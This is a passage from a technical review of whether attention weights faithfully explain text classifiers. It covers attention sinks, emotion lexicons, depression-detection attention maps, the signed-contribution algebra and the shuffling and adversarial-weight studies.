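Much of a transformer's attention goes to tokens that mean very little. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a passage would together receive about 1/64 of it. Heads in the early layers attended more to the classification token, and heads in the deepest layers attended more to full stops and commas. *JTCSE* (2025) also reports that the deeper layers of BERT-like models concentrate attention on the separator or the final punctuation mark.

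Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them and defines a sink as a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little to the task. The explanation it discusses most widely is that the softmax function makes each row of weights sum to 1, even if no other token is relevant to that position, so the model learns to put the surplus where it does no harm. For example, in a BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes to the attention on separators barely affected BERT's output.

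Large language models show the same pattern, usually at the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 405B went to the beginning-of-text marker for a typical prompt. In one head of Gemma 7B, this marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it left the other tokens' vectors nearly unchanged. They argue that sinks are useful because they stop a deep network from blending all its tokens together. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through Gemma without the marker.

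A list of tokens ranked by summed attention in BERT would therefore probably begin with the separator, the full stop and the comma. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), which found sinks at language tags and punctuation in a translation model, recommends keeping only content words before any analysis. This is sensible, but rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the separator, 0.05 to "anxious" and 0.05 to all other words together. After filtering and rescaling, "anxious" has a weight of 0.50, so a practically idle head appears to focus on anxiety. Researchers who present such a word list should at least report how much attention the filter removed.

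No standard filter for attention sinks will suit every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components, and disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models that lack at least one of these components still have sinks, so the cause must differ between architectures.

### Testing attention against an emotion lexicon

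Wu and colleagues tested most directly whether a transformer's attention falls on emotional words. They trained two transformers, each with six layers of eight attention heads. The first sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 47.5 per cent accuracy, comparable to other models of this kind. The second used transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their lives. Crowd-workers had rated the valence of the videos every half second, and the model predicted the average rating for each five-second stretch. Its agreement with the ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 for human raters.

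The researchers then ran LAT on the test texts, rescaled the scores in each text to sum to 1, and averaged each word's score over all its occurrences. "Sorry", "painful" and "unsatisfying" scored highly in the reviews, and "congratulations", "freaking" and "comfortable" in the life stories. Very common function words did not score highly. "Not" ranked second in the therapy-journal table, but that table used sums instead of averages. Wu and colleagues describe no correction for text length, which also affects averages.

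For an outside standard they used a lexicon in which volunteers had rated nearly 14,000 English words for valence from 1 to 9, with about 20 ratings per word. They expected high attention at both ends of the scale, and tested this with the regression

A(w) = b₀ + b₁ Val(w) + b₂ Val(w)² + ε

A(w) is a word's average attention score, Val(w) is its rating, and ε is the error. A positive b₂ means the curve is U-shaped. The estimate of b₂ was 0.283 for the reviews and 0.242 for the life stories (p < 0.001 for both). Gradient scores had no clear curve (p = 0.19 and 0.28).

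These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but the relation is weak. The squared term explains t² / (t² + n − 3) of the variation left after the straight-line term, where t is the squared term's test statistic and n is the number of words. This is about 2 per cent for the reviews (t = 7.04, n = 2,335) and about 6 per cent for the life stories (t = 6.21, n = 660). Emotional words have higher attention on average, but a word's valence rating predicts its attention score poorly.

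A U shape also means that attention reflects how emotional a word is, regardless of whether the emotion is positive or negative. If attention picked out negative words, the scores would fall steadily from the negative end of the scale to the positive end. Instead, "congratulations" ranks alongside "painful". The scores alone would show a reader that both words are emotionally strong, but the reader would need to know English to tell which one is negative. The problem of signs discussed later, which comes from the arithmetic of attention, supports the same conclusion.

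Wu and colleagues interpret the lack of a curve for gradient scores as a sign that attention may offer something gradients do not. But the same result could count against attention. A gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a word, so its flat relation to valence might mean that the output did not depend especially on emotional words. The evidence doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because Wu and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two curves, and attention and gradient scores were closely correlated in the reviews, at 0.80.

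The volunteers rated words in isolation and knew nothing about the models. Agreement with their ratings shows that people consider the high-scoring words emotional, which makes the attention scores plausible. A model could pass this test while basing its predictions on something else. It could also fail because it correctly relied on "not" or "but", which have little emotional content by themselves.

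### Attention maps in depression and suicide-risk classifiers

Papers on mental-health classifiers usually show only a few posts shaded by attention weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multifeature Fusion Attention Network for Suicide Risk Assessment Based on Social Media*, used posts from a Reddit forum about suicide to train a recurrent network that gives each word one attention weight. The network sorted posts into four levels of risk, from a (low) to d (high). The paper shows four shaded posts, two of which the network classified correctly. In one of these two, a level c post, the weights were large on "tired of trying" and "can't keep going".

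The other two posts are more informative. In a level b post, the model put large weights on "how" and "their last words" and predicted level d. Li and colleagues explain that it had not learned that the last words were someone else's. The map alone could not have revealed this. The word "their" should have prevented the mistake, but it was highlighted, so a reader who saw only the shading might well have concluded that the model had taken it into account. A simple test would have been to replace "their" with "my" and compare the two predictions.

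In the fourth post, the largest weights were on "having", "feeling" and "for a year", and the model overestimated the post's risk, which was level a. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where "feeling" often appeared with words for negative emotions. They also found that adding an attention layer raised the F1 score for the four levels from 0.481 to 0.514 in their best configuration, and they conclude that attention captures the core of a text. The gain shows that the layer improves prediction, but not that the words with the largest weights caused the improvement.

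*Explainable depression detection with multi-aspect features using a hybrid deep learning model* (Zogan, Razzak and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that weights both words and whole tweets to identify depressed Twitter users. The paper's evidence for the explanations is the attention map of one such user. The highest-scoring words are "mental" and "illness", and the top tweet begins "One in four experience mental illness", a population statistic that doesn't show how the writer feels. The researchers had also removed common words from the tweets. If they used the standard English list from the toolkit they name, no map could have highlighted "I", "my" or "not", which are on that list.

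The way users were labelled makes the prominence of "mental illness" less surprising. Zogan and colleagues took their users from an existing collection, which *Emotion-Based Reinforcement Attention Network for Depression Detection on Social Media* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses and describes in detail. The collection's creators labelled users as depressed if they had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression, and as non-depressed if they had never posted anything containing "depress". A classifier can separate these two groups fairly well by detecting who talks about mental health.

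Cui and colleagues' own model first selects posts that seem relevant to depression and then gives each one an attention weight. For one of the two users they show, the top post contains "my depression". For the other, the selection includes "The view's really nice from here" and a fan's praise for a pop group, and one of these irrelevant posts has a high weight. Cui and colleagues suspect that the strong emotion in such posts is responsible. This would fit the U-shaped curve, since a post can be emotional without being about depression.

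*AttentionDep*, a more recent and elaborate design, applies several attention heads to the words of a Reddit post, combines neighbouring words into pairs, and relates the pairs to a graph of 6,371 facts about mental health, drawn largely from Wikipedia. Pairs can express things that single words cannot, such as "pretending happy". On posts with four levels of severity, the full model had a graded F1 score, which accounts for the order of the levels, of 0.795, compared with 0.741 with single words.

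The evidence for the highlighted words consists of example posts for the four levels of depression. In a moderate case, the pair "abusive relationship" has more weight than either word alone, as does "diagnosed anxiety" in a severe case. In the example with minimal depression, "stereotype" and "disgustingly" still receive attention. *AttentionDep* also argues mathematically that the output's sensitivity to a feature is proportional to the feature's attention weight. This holds for a simple weighted average with fixed weights, but only for sensitivity to the vector that the weight multiplies. This model has several further steps between the word weights and the output.

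The published formula for the pair weights gives each pair one weight for every concept in the graph, but then applies these weights to the vectors of the pairs. The multiplication works only if there are as many concepts as pairs, perhaps through padding, and it is unclear how the researchers obtained a single score for "abusive relationship". They report no experiment that removes the highlighted words or compares them with randomly chosen ones, and they leave quantifying how the weights correspond to signs of depression to future work.

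## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

An attention weight multiplies a hidden state, so its effect on the prediction depends on what that state contains. The same weight can make a prediction of "negative" more likely, make it less likely or have almost no effect. For a classifier with one attention layer and two classes, we can separate the weight from the quantity it multiplies in a few lines of algebra.

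### Splitting the score into weights and pushes

From the weighted average v = Σₜ αₜhₜ, the output layer computes a score for each class, using one row of C and one entry of c. With two classes, "negative" and "not negative", the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Let w be the row of C for "negative" minus the other row, and let b be the same difference for the entries of c. Then

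s = w · v + b = Σₜ αₜ (w · hₜ) + b = Σₜ αₜcₜ + b

p(negative) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The number cₜ = w · hₜ measures how strongly the hidden state at word t favours the label "negative", with values below zero counting against that label. Multiplying cₜ by the attention weight αₜ gives the word's signed contribution, αₜcₜ. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) uses the same decomposition and calls cₜ a polarity score. An attention map shows αₜ but not cₜ, so a word with a large weight on the map may still contribute little to the prediction.

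In the invented example below, "i" and "am" each have a weight of 0.05 and a push of 0 in both texts, and b is 0.

| Text | Word | Weight | Push | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i am so worried | so | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| i am so worried | worried | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| i am not worried | not | 0.30 | −2 | −0.60 |
| i am not worried | worried | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.30 |

The first text scores 2.40, which gives a probability of 0.92 for "negative". The second scores −0.90, which gives 0.29. Summed attention for "worried" is 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35, much more than the 0.30 for "not", although "worried" raised the score in one text and lowered it in the other. Its signed contributions sum to 1.95, which also hides this difference. A word list should therefore report the positive and negative parts separately, here 2.25 and −0.30.

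Shickel and colleagues sorted their attention scores by predicted class, which would help in this example because the two occurrences of "worried" would go in different columns. But the column depends on the prediction for the whole text. If "i am not worried" came before a long complaint about work, the classifier would probably label the entry negative, and the attention on "worried" would count towards the negative column regardless of the word's push. The journal classifier also has four labels, so each hidden state has a separate push for each label but only one attention weight.

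Even a signed contribution needs careful reading, because the weights sum to 1. Suppose a word disappears, the other hidden states stay as they are, and the remaining words share out its weight in proportion to their own. With b = 0, the score falls by

αₜ(cₜ − s) / (1 − αₜ)

Removing "so" from the first text would raise the score from 2.40 to 2.65, even though the word's contribution was positive, because its push of 1 is below the weighted average of 2.40. In a real deletion, the hidden states would also change.

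### Weights have no sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead because they have no sign. They removed or masked the word with the largest score in each text and recorded whether the model became less confident in its prediction. If the word had supported the prediction, confidence should fall. When they chose the word by its attention weight, confidence rose in 31 per cent of cases on Yelp reviews.

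They also tried multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the two-class model above, the derivative of s with respect to αₜ is cₜ, so this product is the signed contribution. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the top word's effect went in the opposite direction to its score.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 |
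| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15 | 7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a score must be able to show direction. The scores in the last row complicate this, because they have no signs either, yet they did about as well as the sign alone on Yelp and much better on news. Attention weights therefore seem to fail in two ways: they can't show that a word works against the prediction, and they often rank the wrong word highest. The test is also limited, because it examines only one word per text, and a text with a word missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

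Weights and pushes are still related, however. Sun and Lu analysed how training changes both in a simple classifier whose attention layer works directly on word vectors, without a recurrent network. They predicted that words strongly associated with either class would usually develop large pushes and high attention scores before the softmax. Their experiments on film reviews and newsgroup posts supported this prediction. This is a possible mechanism for the U-shaped relation between valence and attention that Wu and colleagues found.

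The pattern depended on the constant by which Sun and Lu divided the attention scores before the softmax. With a constant of 10, strongly positive and strongly negative words both had higher scores than neutral ones in a collection of film-review sentences. With a constant of 100, the positive words fell below the neutral ones, but accuracy fell only from 82.2 to 81.2 per cent. With 10,000, the weights were almost equal and accuracy was still 79.6 per cent, because the words' pushes toward a positive or negative prediction carried most of the information on their own. A researcher who compared only the attention maps of these models might conclude that they used very different words.

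### A hidden state carries other words

In the example, the push at "worried" drops from 3 to −0.5 because the hidden state there carries information from "not". If it had stayed at 3, "i am not worried" would score 1.20 instead of −0.90, and the probability of "negative" would be 0.77. "Not" has most of its effect through the hidden state at "worried", and an attention map does not attribute that effect to "not". Part of the weight of 0.60 at "worried" may also be due to "not", since the network computes the weight from the same hidden state. The same problem arises with any word that changes the meaning of its neighbours.

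Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured such mixing in BERT. They computed how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token, then scaled the responses to sum to 1. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30 per cent of positions.

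The original word is still recognisable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear transformation to turn last-layer vectors back into input vectors, and the closest token in the sentence was the right one 93 per cent of the time. So it is fair to call a vector "the one at 'worried'", but wrong to assume that everything in it came from that word. On average, most of the context came from nearby words, and these often include a negation. The measurements come from BERT before any training to classify texts, and the amount of mixing in the recurrent journal classifier could be quite different.

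Researchers can try to reduce the problem during training. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes how Tutek and Šnajder added a training objective that ties each hidden state more closely to its own word, which also changed the attention weights. A closer tie makes it more reasonable to display a hidden state's weight over its word, but the hidden state still needs some context for the classifier to tell "worried" from "not worried".

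### When hidden states are nearly alike

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the values it combines. If every push in a text is between 1.9 and 2.1 and b = 0, the score is in that range too, and the probability of "negative" stays between 0.87 and 0.89 whatever the weights. Putting 90 per cent of the attention on "worried" would give almost the same result as putting it on "the". But in "i am not worried", the pushes run from −2 to 0, so different weights could give any probability between 0.12 and 0.50.

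Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that recurrent classifiers are often close to the first situation. They studied LSTMs, a type of recurrent network similar to the one in the journal classifier, and measured how closely the hidden states of a text point in the same direction:

conicity = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

Here h̄ is the average of the text's T hidden states, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A conicity of 1 means all the hidden states point the same way. Average conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 across the tasks. It was 0.68 for film-review sentences, compared with 0.25 for vectors with random directions, and 0.53 for Yelp reviews, compared with 0.14.

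These hidden states are much more alike than expected by chance, but a cosine of 0.68 corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees, so they are not almost identical. Conicity also does not account for the lengths of the vectors or the direction w that determines the push, so a high value makes similar pushes likely but does not guarantee them. Mohankumar and colleagues also provide more direct evidence that on several datasets, randomly shuffling a text's weights hardly changed the output.

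They suspect that similar hidden states also explain why trivial tokens receive attention. If each hidden state summarises the whole text, the model can get that summary from a full stop as well as from "terrible". In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention. The journal researchers had removed punctuation, so their word table could not show attention on it, even if their model's hidden states were similar.

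Mohankumar and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the average of the earlier ones. The other adds conicity to the training loss, which penalises hidden states that are too similar. On Yelp reviews, the second method reduced conicity from 0.53 to 0.06 and the attention on punctuation to 3.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 95.6 to 95.4 per cent. On film-review sentences, accuracy fell by nearly two percentage points.

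To test whether the new weights were more informative, they trained a separate program to select a small set of words from which the classifier could still make accurate predictions. On the film-review sentences, the selected words received 35 per cent of the attention in the ordinary network and 62 per cent in the modified one. Annotators also preferred the modified network's heat-maps for 72 per cent of the Yelp reviews, but this is evidence only that the heat-maps look plausible. Both remedies require training a new classifier, so neither can correct a word list taken from an existing classifier, and the new weights still have no signs.

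### What gradient and LIME scores add

Lopardo and colleagues worked out exactly how the push enters two other kinds of score. They studied a transformer with a single attention layer, in which only the classification token's query matters and each value vector vₜ depends on one word and its position. There is no mixing of context before the attention layer, so their results isolate what the output layer does to a word. With one head, the output is

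f = W Σₜ αₜvₜ

where W is the output layer. The number Wvₜ plays the part of the push cₜ. The gradient with respect to the word's input vector eₜ is

∇f = αₜ WᵥᵀWᵀ + (αₜ/√d) W(vₜ − Σₛ αₛvₛ) Wₖᵀq

Here Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that turn an input vector into a value and a key, q is the query, and d is the length of the keys. The first term is the word's effect through its value, with all the weights held fixed. Multiplying this term by eₜ, as the gradient times input method does, gives the signed contribution αₜWvₜ. The second term is the word's effect through the weights, and it compares the word's value with the weighted average, just as the earlier calculation compared the push of "so" with the average push.

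For LIME, which here puts an "unknown word" marker in place of each removed word, Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximation that applies to any word occurring once:

LIME score ≈ (3/2)(αₜWvₜ − α′ₜWv′ₜ)

where the primes indicate the weight and value of the marker at the same position. LIME therefore compares the word's signed contribution with that of its replacement. If the marker itself pushes towards "negative", a mildly negative word can receive a score near zero, so the choice of marker matters.

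Both formulas contain αₜWvₜ. If the output layer maps a word's value to zero (Wvₜ = 0), Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the word's weight has no influence, however large it is. This is true of the word's own contribution, but the word can still have an indirect effect, because a weight of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all the others and shrinks their contributions. The second term of the gradient includes this effect, but the LIME approximation does not.

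The gradient formula is exact for this model, while the LIME formula assumes a long text without repeated words. Neither result covers deeper networks, because the model has only one layer and no residual connections or feed-forward steps. As a first check on a deeper network, Lopardo and colleagues trained a film-review classifier with six layers and six heads per layer. For one review that it classified as negative, the correlation between LIME scores and average first-layer attention was −0.42. When they ignored the signs of the LIME scores, the correlation was 0.67. Attention thus roughly tracked how strongly each word influenced the prediction but not the direction of that influence, although a single review is very little evidence.

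The journal classifier also has only one attention layer, but a recurrent network comes before it. The formula for signed contributions still holds exactly for the hidden states but not for the input words, because changing the word "not" changes the hidden states, and therefore the weights and pushes, at every position.

### Weighting by vector length

In a transformer with many layers, no fixed direction w at each layer stands for "negative". A head's output is a sum of terms αⱼf(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose a simpler correction, which scores each token by the length of its term, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖, instead of by αⱼ alone.

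In BERT, separator tokens had large weights but short vectors on the same Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separators therefore added little to the heads' outputs, which fits the usual explanation of attention sinks. Adding the heads' weighted vectors before measuring the length is also a better way to combine heads than averaging their weights, because it allows opposite vectors to cancel.

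Common words had shorter vectors too. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus seems to reduce the contribution of common words through the length of their vectors, which an attention map does not show. This matters for summed attention, which already favors common words. "Not" might lose some of its lead in a list based on vector lengths, but training on valence could also lengthen its vectors, since the word matters more for that task.

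Kobayashi and colleagues checked their scores against an outside standard by using a German-to-English translation model to match words in the two languages. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with attention weights and 25.0 per cent with vector lengths.

A vector's length doesn't show its direction, which matters for valence. Suppose w = (1, 0), so that only the first entry of a vector affects the score. The vector (0, 5) is long but has a push of 0, while (−1, 0) is short but has a push of −1, away from "negative". Length ranks the first vector higher and can't show the sign of the second vector's push. This is consistent with tests by Liu and colleagues, in which raw attention and attention weighted by vector length were the worst at identifying direction. Weighting by length corrects the size of a token's term, but it doesn't give the term's sign or separate a word from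 its context.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a text has three words with pushes of 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a score of 2.0, and therefore the same prediction, even though the first map highlights the middle word and the second highlights the two outer words.

Brunner and colleagues proved a general version of this for transformers. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. In the base version of BERT, each head combines value vectors of 64 numbers. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some changes to the weights cancel out exactly and leave the head's output the same. The new weights must also be positive and sum to 1. With at least 66 tokens, some of these changes keep the sum at 1, and small enough ones keep every weight positive because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero.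 Infinitely many sets of weights then give the same head output and the same prediction.

An average journal entry of 41 tokens is too short for this proof to apply. But the proof is about reproducing a head's whole output vector, and in a classifier with one attention layer, alternative weights only need to reproduce the final scores. By the same counting, three words are enough to allow alternative weights when there are two classes, and five when there are four, so almost every journal entry is long enough.

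Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the component of the weights that cancels out in the head's output. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on separators in the middle layers. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes "efficient" attention weights that form a probability distribution. Kobayashi and colleagues note that effective attention accounts for whether a weight cancels out but, unlike their own method, not for the length of the vector it multiplies. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective and ordinary attention are identical in BERT, so the correction would leave most attention maps of journal entries unchanged.

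*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a model produces its weights. The model computes them from queries and keys, and the size of the key vectors limits which sets of weights are possible. The model may therefore be unable to produce an alternative that the proof allows. A trained model also computes only one set of weights for each text, which anyone with access to the model can read. Non-identifiability doesn't make those weights incorrect, but it means that the prediction alone can't justify the explanation an attention map seems to offer, because a map with a different emphasis could accompany the same prediction. Jain and Wallace searched for such alternatives in trained recurrent classifiers and often found them.

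## What happens when attention is changed or removed

From 2019, researchers tested attention weights in trained classifiers by shuffling them, replacing them, making them all equal or setting some to zero, and by deleting the words that the weights highlighted. Most of these experiments used a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. This design is old, but it is close to the therapy-journal classifier of 2017, so the results apply fairly directly to the journal word table.

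### Agreement with other scores

Jain and Wallace trained LSTM classifiers on film reviews, news stories, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge notes, among other texts. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight, by gradient score and by leave-one-out score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of word pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no relation.

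For film-review sentences in the negative class, the average τ was 0.40 between attention and gradient scores and 0.34 between attention and leave-one-out scores. This means that attention ranked about 70 and 67 per cent of word pairs, respectively, in the same order as those scores, compared with 50 per cent for a random ranking. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the average τ with gradient scores was only about 0.1. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before taking the weighted average, τ for the film-review sentences was 0.69. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because the recurrent network mixes information from different words.

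A low τ can be partly an artefact of words that barely affect the output. The film-review sentences average 19 words, and a 19-word sentence has 171 pairs of words. If two words matter and the other 17 have almost no effect, 136 of the pairs consist of two irrelevant words, whose order is close to random. Attention could rank the two important words highest every time and still reach a τ of only about 0.20. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but reply that the same noise should weaken the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores, yet these generally agreed with each other much better than with attention. However, both scores measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree on small effects as well as large ones. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention does better on the few most important words.

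### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They randomly shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had a very large weight. For the hostile film review with attention on "waste", it was 0.006. Small changes are expected whenever the hidden states in a text push the output in similar ways.

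They also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ log(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ log(βₜ/mₜ), with mₜ = (αₜ + βₜ)/2

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when two sets of weights highlight entirely different words. For many texts the search came close to this maximum, and a large original weight made that only slightly less likely. In the hostile review, the attention moved from "waste" to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, a confident negative prediction.

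Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only fairly similar alternative weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, presumably names of the disease or its treatments, are almost enough to identify these notes. Notes without the diagnosis contain no comparable words, and the search easily found very different weights for them.

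### Could "worried" be a decisive word?

Like the decisive words in the diabetes notes, "worried" is a precise sign of a label, since about 99 per cent of its attention fell in entries that the journal classifier predicted to be negative. But a precise sign of a label does not necessarily decide the prediction. Only about 17 per cent of the training notes had the diabetes label, so a classifier that cannot use the decisive words will probably predict "no diabetes". In the journals, 63.5 per cent of the entries were negative, so a classifier that ignored "worried" would probably still predict "negative" for many of them.

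Patients also tend to express distress in several words. If an entry contains "worried", "anxious" and "cant", the classifier may need only one of them to predict "negative". "Worried" is most likely to be decisive in a short entry with no other emotional words. A simple way to find out how often it is decisive would be to shuffle the weights only in entries that contain "worried" and record how far the probability of "negative" falls.

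### Removing items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero instead of moving them. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 and reran only the output layer, so the hidden states did not change. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. Some models followed the two-level design of Yang and colleagues, and others had one attention layer over all the words. Before the attention layer, some models used a recurrent network, some computed each hidden state only from neighbouring words, and some did not mix information between words at all.

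Serrano and Smith began by removing only the item with the largest weight. In the two-level recurrent models, the final attention layer assigns weights to sentences, and removing the top sentence nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. In the exceptions, the two sentences usually had similar weights. This is evidence that the weights carry some information about importance. But many of the effects were tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In all four datasets, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84 per cent of texts, perhaps because several sentences in a text were each enough to determine the decision. Kadem and Zheng say the study showed that removing words with low attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures, but Serrano and Smith don't report this.

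Next, they removed items one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with rankings by two other measures: the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and the product of weight and gradient. In a two-class model, the gradient corresponds to a word's push and the product to its signed contribution.

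Removing items in order of attention often changed a model's decision sooner than removing them in random order, but later than removing them in order of gradient. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. Serrano and Smith show the share of items removed only in box plots, but in several of these the median is at or close to 1, so at least half of the texts kept their original label until almost nothing was left. Models without mixing changed their decisions much sooner, and in these models the attention order did at least as well as the gradient order.

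In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ran a similar test but deleted words from the text itself, which also changes the hidden states. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete before the classifier's decision changed, across five collections of reviews, tweets, news and hospital notes.

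| What comes before the attention layer | Ranked by attention | Ranked by gradient | Ranked by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Neighbouring words only | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Each word separately | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In a 39-word journal entry, a share of 0.56 would be about 22 words. A high share does not by itself show that the ranking is poor, because a decision may depend on many words. Comparing the rankings within each row is more informative. Changing the LSTM classifiers' decisions took about a fifth fewer deletions when words were ranked by gradient rather than by attention, so attention did not put the most influential words first. Deleting only the word with the highest attention changed the LSTM's decision in 6.2 per cent of texts.

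Mohankumar and colleagues also found that ordinary LSTM classifiers often kept their decision until a large share of the hidden states had been removed, although in question answering the decision changed quickly. Chrysostomou and Aletras propose a remedy that learns a context-independent score for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies the word's hidden state by that score. With the simplest version, the share of words they had to delete to change an LSTM classifier's decision fell from 0.44 to 0.20 when they ranked words by the product of attention weight and gradient, but only from 0.56 to 0.48 when they ranked words by attention alone.

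### Uniform attention, random seeds and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but objected to their adversarial weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, but the search for adversarial weights bypassed that layer, so the network might never produce the weights it found. The search also treated each text separately, which left it a lot of freedom to choose weights for a film review of 179 words. Finally, nobody had measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs.

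Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of LSTM and most of the same data. They first trained a version with uniform attention, in which every word has the same weight. They also built a context-free model, which processes each word separately, and gave it several sets of weights in turn. The table shows F1 scores for the positive class.

| Model and weights | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Anaemia notes | Diabetes notes |
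|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.775 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.822 | 0.879 | 0.899 | 0.706 |
| Context-free, uniform | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.404 |
| Context-free, its own learned weights | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.920 | 0.699 |
| Context-free, weights from the LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.753 |
| Context-free, weights from the adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.932 | 0.503 |

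Uniform attention lowered the LSTM's performance very little on film-review sentences and considerably more on diabetes notes. On two collections of news texts, the drop was less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both news collections from their further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The journal classifier needs the same comparison, since its texts are short like the film-review sentences. However, a small drop shows only that a model can perform the task nearly as well without learned attention. A network that has learned unequal weights may still depend on them, because its hidden states were trained together with those weights.

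To measure normal variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM eight more times from different random starting values (seeds). The attention weights changed surprisingly little on film-review sentences but differed widely between seeds on notes without a diabetes diagnosis. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these notes are therefore less remarkable. Similarly, if another seed would have moved "uncomfortable" far down a table that ranks words by summed attention weight, the word's rank depends partly on the seed.

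The context-free model gave the strongest evidence in favour of attention. On diabetes notes, its F1 score was 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. In all four datasets, the LSTM's weights also worked better than the ones the context-free model learned. The LSTM's weights must contain useful information about the texts, because arbitrary weights would not have helped. But this doesn't make them a faithful explanation of the LSTM, because they also reflect context, which the context-free model lacks. For example, the LSTM could give "worried" less weight after "not".

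Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a whole network as an adversary, instead of searching for new weights text by text. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(pₐ, p₀) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α₀)

where pₐ and αₐ are the adversary's output and weights, and p₀ and α₀ are those of the original network. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, and KL measures how far the two sets of weights diverge. A larger λ rewards different weights more strongly.

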